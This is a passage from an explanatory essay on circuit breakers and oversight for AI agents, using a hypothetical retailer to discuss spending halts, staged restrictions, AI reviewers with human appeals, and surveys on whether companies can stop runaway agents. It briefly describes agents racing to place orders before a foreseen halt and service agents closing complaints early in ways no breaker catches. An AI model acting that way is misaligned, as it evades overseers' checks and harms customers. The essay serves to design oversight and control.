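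A halt can also do harm before it begins. Investors who expect to be unable to sell may sell early, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that produces the effect and reports supporting patterns in S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Volatility and trading both rose as the market approached a trigger, though whatever was driving prices down could also have caused some of the rise. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a halt triggered by a 5% price move. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it.

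Other studies found no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short halts on two European trading venues. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, whether or not traders knew where it was. The World Federation of Exchanges likewise found that traders held back just before the 2020 trading halts in American markets.

The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement, since traders have less reason to rush to trade before a short one. The trigger matters too. Chen thinks a tight limit is likely to backfire in a volatile market such as China's, and that regulators should look for signs that trading has actually broken down. In theory, a halt triggered by volatility instead of price also weakens the magnet effect, according to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

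### A circuit breaker for the cardboard agent

Suppose a fault makes 10,000 copies of the cardboard agent each place a $3,000 order every minute. Together they spend $500,000 a second. The most the retailer can spend before a halt is:

spending before the halt = limit + spending rate × delay

With a limit of $1 million and a delay of two seconds, the agents spend $2 million. If the system instead alerts an employee who takes five minutes to respond, they spend about $151 million. A gateway that deducts each order from a shared allowance before approving it has no such delay, so spending stops at $1 million, but every order has to wait for the same counter.

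A language model would be too slow to act as the breaker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) timed one trading system built from language models at over four minutes per decision, long enough for the faulty cardboard agents to spend $120 million. The paper recommends a "fast path" of preset safety actions alongside the slower reasoning. It accepts that the fast path will cause a few false halts in each calm hour, which the retailer might tolerate for large payments but probably not for customer service.

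The same paper advises that a trading agent that reaches its loss limit should stop without selling what it holds. The retailer can safely freeze a payment that hasn't left its account. But if it freezes an agent that has accepted a returned kettle and not yet issued the refund, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. Each transaction should therefore finish or reverse before the agent stops.

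Tomašev and colleagues propose restricting agents in stages. The mildest step slows particular agents or raises their transaction costs, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity until someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The retailer's gateways would have to stop together, because otherwise orders would move to any gateway still open, as they did with Accenture.

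Agents might also rush to place orders if they could see a halt coming. The retailer could discourage this by keeping the first halt short and letting staff approve urgent orders during it. A more basic weakness is that circuit breakers catch only sudden bursts of activity. If service agents close a few more complaints too early each week, no breaker will trip, and reviewers will have to find the problem by sampling.

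### AI enforcers and human appeal

AI reviewers could read all 1.44 billion actions and judge conduct that no fixed rule describes. They could also intervene while an agent is still working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that somebody must do this, because checking only finished work misses errors. People would then hear appeals.

The difficulty is the number of appeals. If the AI reviewers wrongly block one action in 1,000, they make 1.44 million mistakes a day. If 1% of those lead a buyer, customer or supplier to appeal, and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the retailer would need 600 people to hear them, more than twice as many as it needed for the random checks. If the reviewers wrongly blocked only one action in 20,000, there would be 720 appeals a day, and 30 people could hear them.

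Appeals also reveal only the orders that were wrongly blocked, because nobody appeals when an AI reviewer approves a fraudulent one. People therefore still have to check a sample of the orders the reviewers approve, especially if the reviewers run on the same model as the agents they judge. The people hearing appeals may also tire and start agreeing with whatever the AI decided. To test for this, the retailer could send some cases to two people and show only one of them the AI's decision.

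AI companies have not shown that this works at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using "scalable oversight" in production. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than people with limited human oversight. Companies do use AI to monitor running agents, but monitoring helps only if it is quick. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's tool flagged unusual activity eight days after hundreds of agents had joined in.

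### Whether companies can stop their agents

Many companies lack even a basic way to cut off an AI agent's spending in real time. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports an August VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, in which 21% relied "solely on reactive monitoring, such as post-hoc logs" to control what agents spend. Another 30% used budget caps or similar limits built into their platforms, and 25% had built gateways to intercept runaway agents.

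With 107 respondents, the 21% has a margin of error of about eight points. The problem may also be larger than that figure suggests, because another quarter of respondents controlled costs by sending heavy work to cheaper models, which would reduce the bill from a runaway agent without stopping it. Reliance on after-the-fact monitoring differed little by company size, at 18% of enterprises with at least 10,000 employees and 23% of smaller ones. The survey covered spending, so it doesn't show how many companies could stop an agent that was leaking data or deleting files.

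Companies may be growing more cautious about leaving decisions to automated checks. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers another VentureBeat survey, conducted in August with 140 respondents. Among those whose organizations used autonomous agents, 56% let agents change live systems without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The surveys had different, self-selected respondents, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Among respondents whose organizations tested AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year.

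A stop control may fail when it is needed. American exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group. The retailer could run a similar drill by starting a harmless runaway agent without warning the staff, then timing how long it takes to stop the agent and every helper it has created.

### What can run at machine speed

Software gives the enforcer some advantages, as defenders of city methods rightly argue. Police can't freeze everyone in a street while they work out who took a wallet, but the retailer can pause 10,000 purchasing agents while it reads their logs and reruns suspicious orders. It can then restart the innocent agents where they left off. These advantages depend on complete logs and a pause that reaches every copy of an agent. They also don't extend beyond the company, since pausing an agent doesn't recall an email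 it has already sent to a supplier.

Each institution has parts that can run at machine speed and parts that can't:

| Institution | At machine speed | At human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Refuse a connection | Draw the boundaries and grant unusual exceptions |
| Licensing | Run an exam, check a licence, suspend a changed agent | Decide what the exam should cover |
| Policing | Keep logs, pause agents, replay a case | Decide who is responsible and set lasting penalties |
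| Public health surveillance | Count cases, trace contacts, hold messages | Define a case and judge whether a new pattern is harmful |
| Courts | Gather the records and suspend a penalty | Hear the appeal |

Software can draft a new rule in seconds, but the people affected need time to read it and object, and the rule's results may take weeks to appear. If the retailer changes when agents may close a complaint, it won't know whether customers are better off until enough of them have replied. Appeals also take time, because a supplier accused of fraud may need several days to find its delivery records.

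Cities combine fast and slow enforcement. A health inspector who finds sewage in a kitchen can often close it on the spot, and the owner can contest the closure later. The retailer could likewise let software impose any measure that is easy to reverse, such as a pause or a held payment, while people decide on permanent bans and whether to dismiss claims.

Temporary measures can become permanent if hearings fall behind. If 720 people appeal each day and staff can hear only 600 appeals, 3,600 cases will be waiting after a month. Each automatic suspension should therefore expire on a set date unless a named manager renews it. If managers keep renewing suspensions that nobody has examined, the retailer needs more people to hear appeals or software that makes fewer mistakes.
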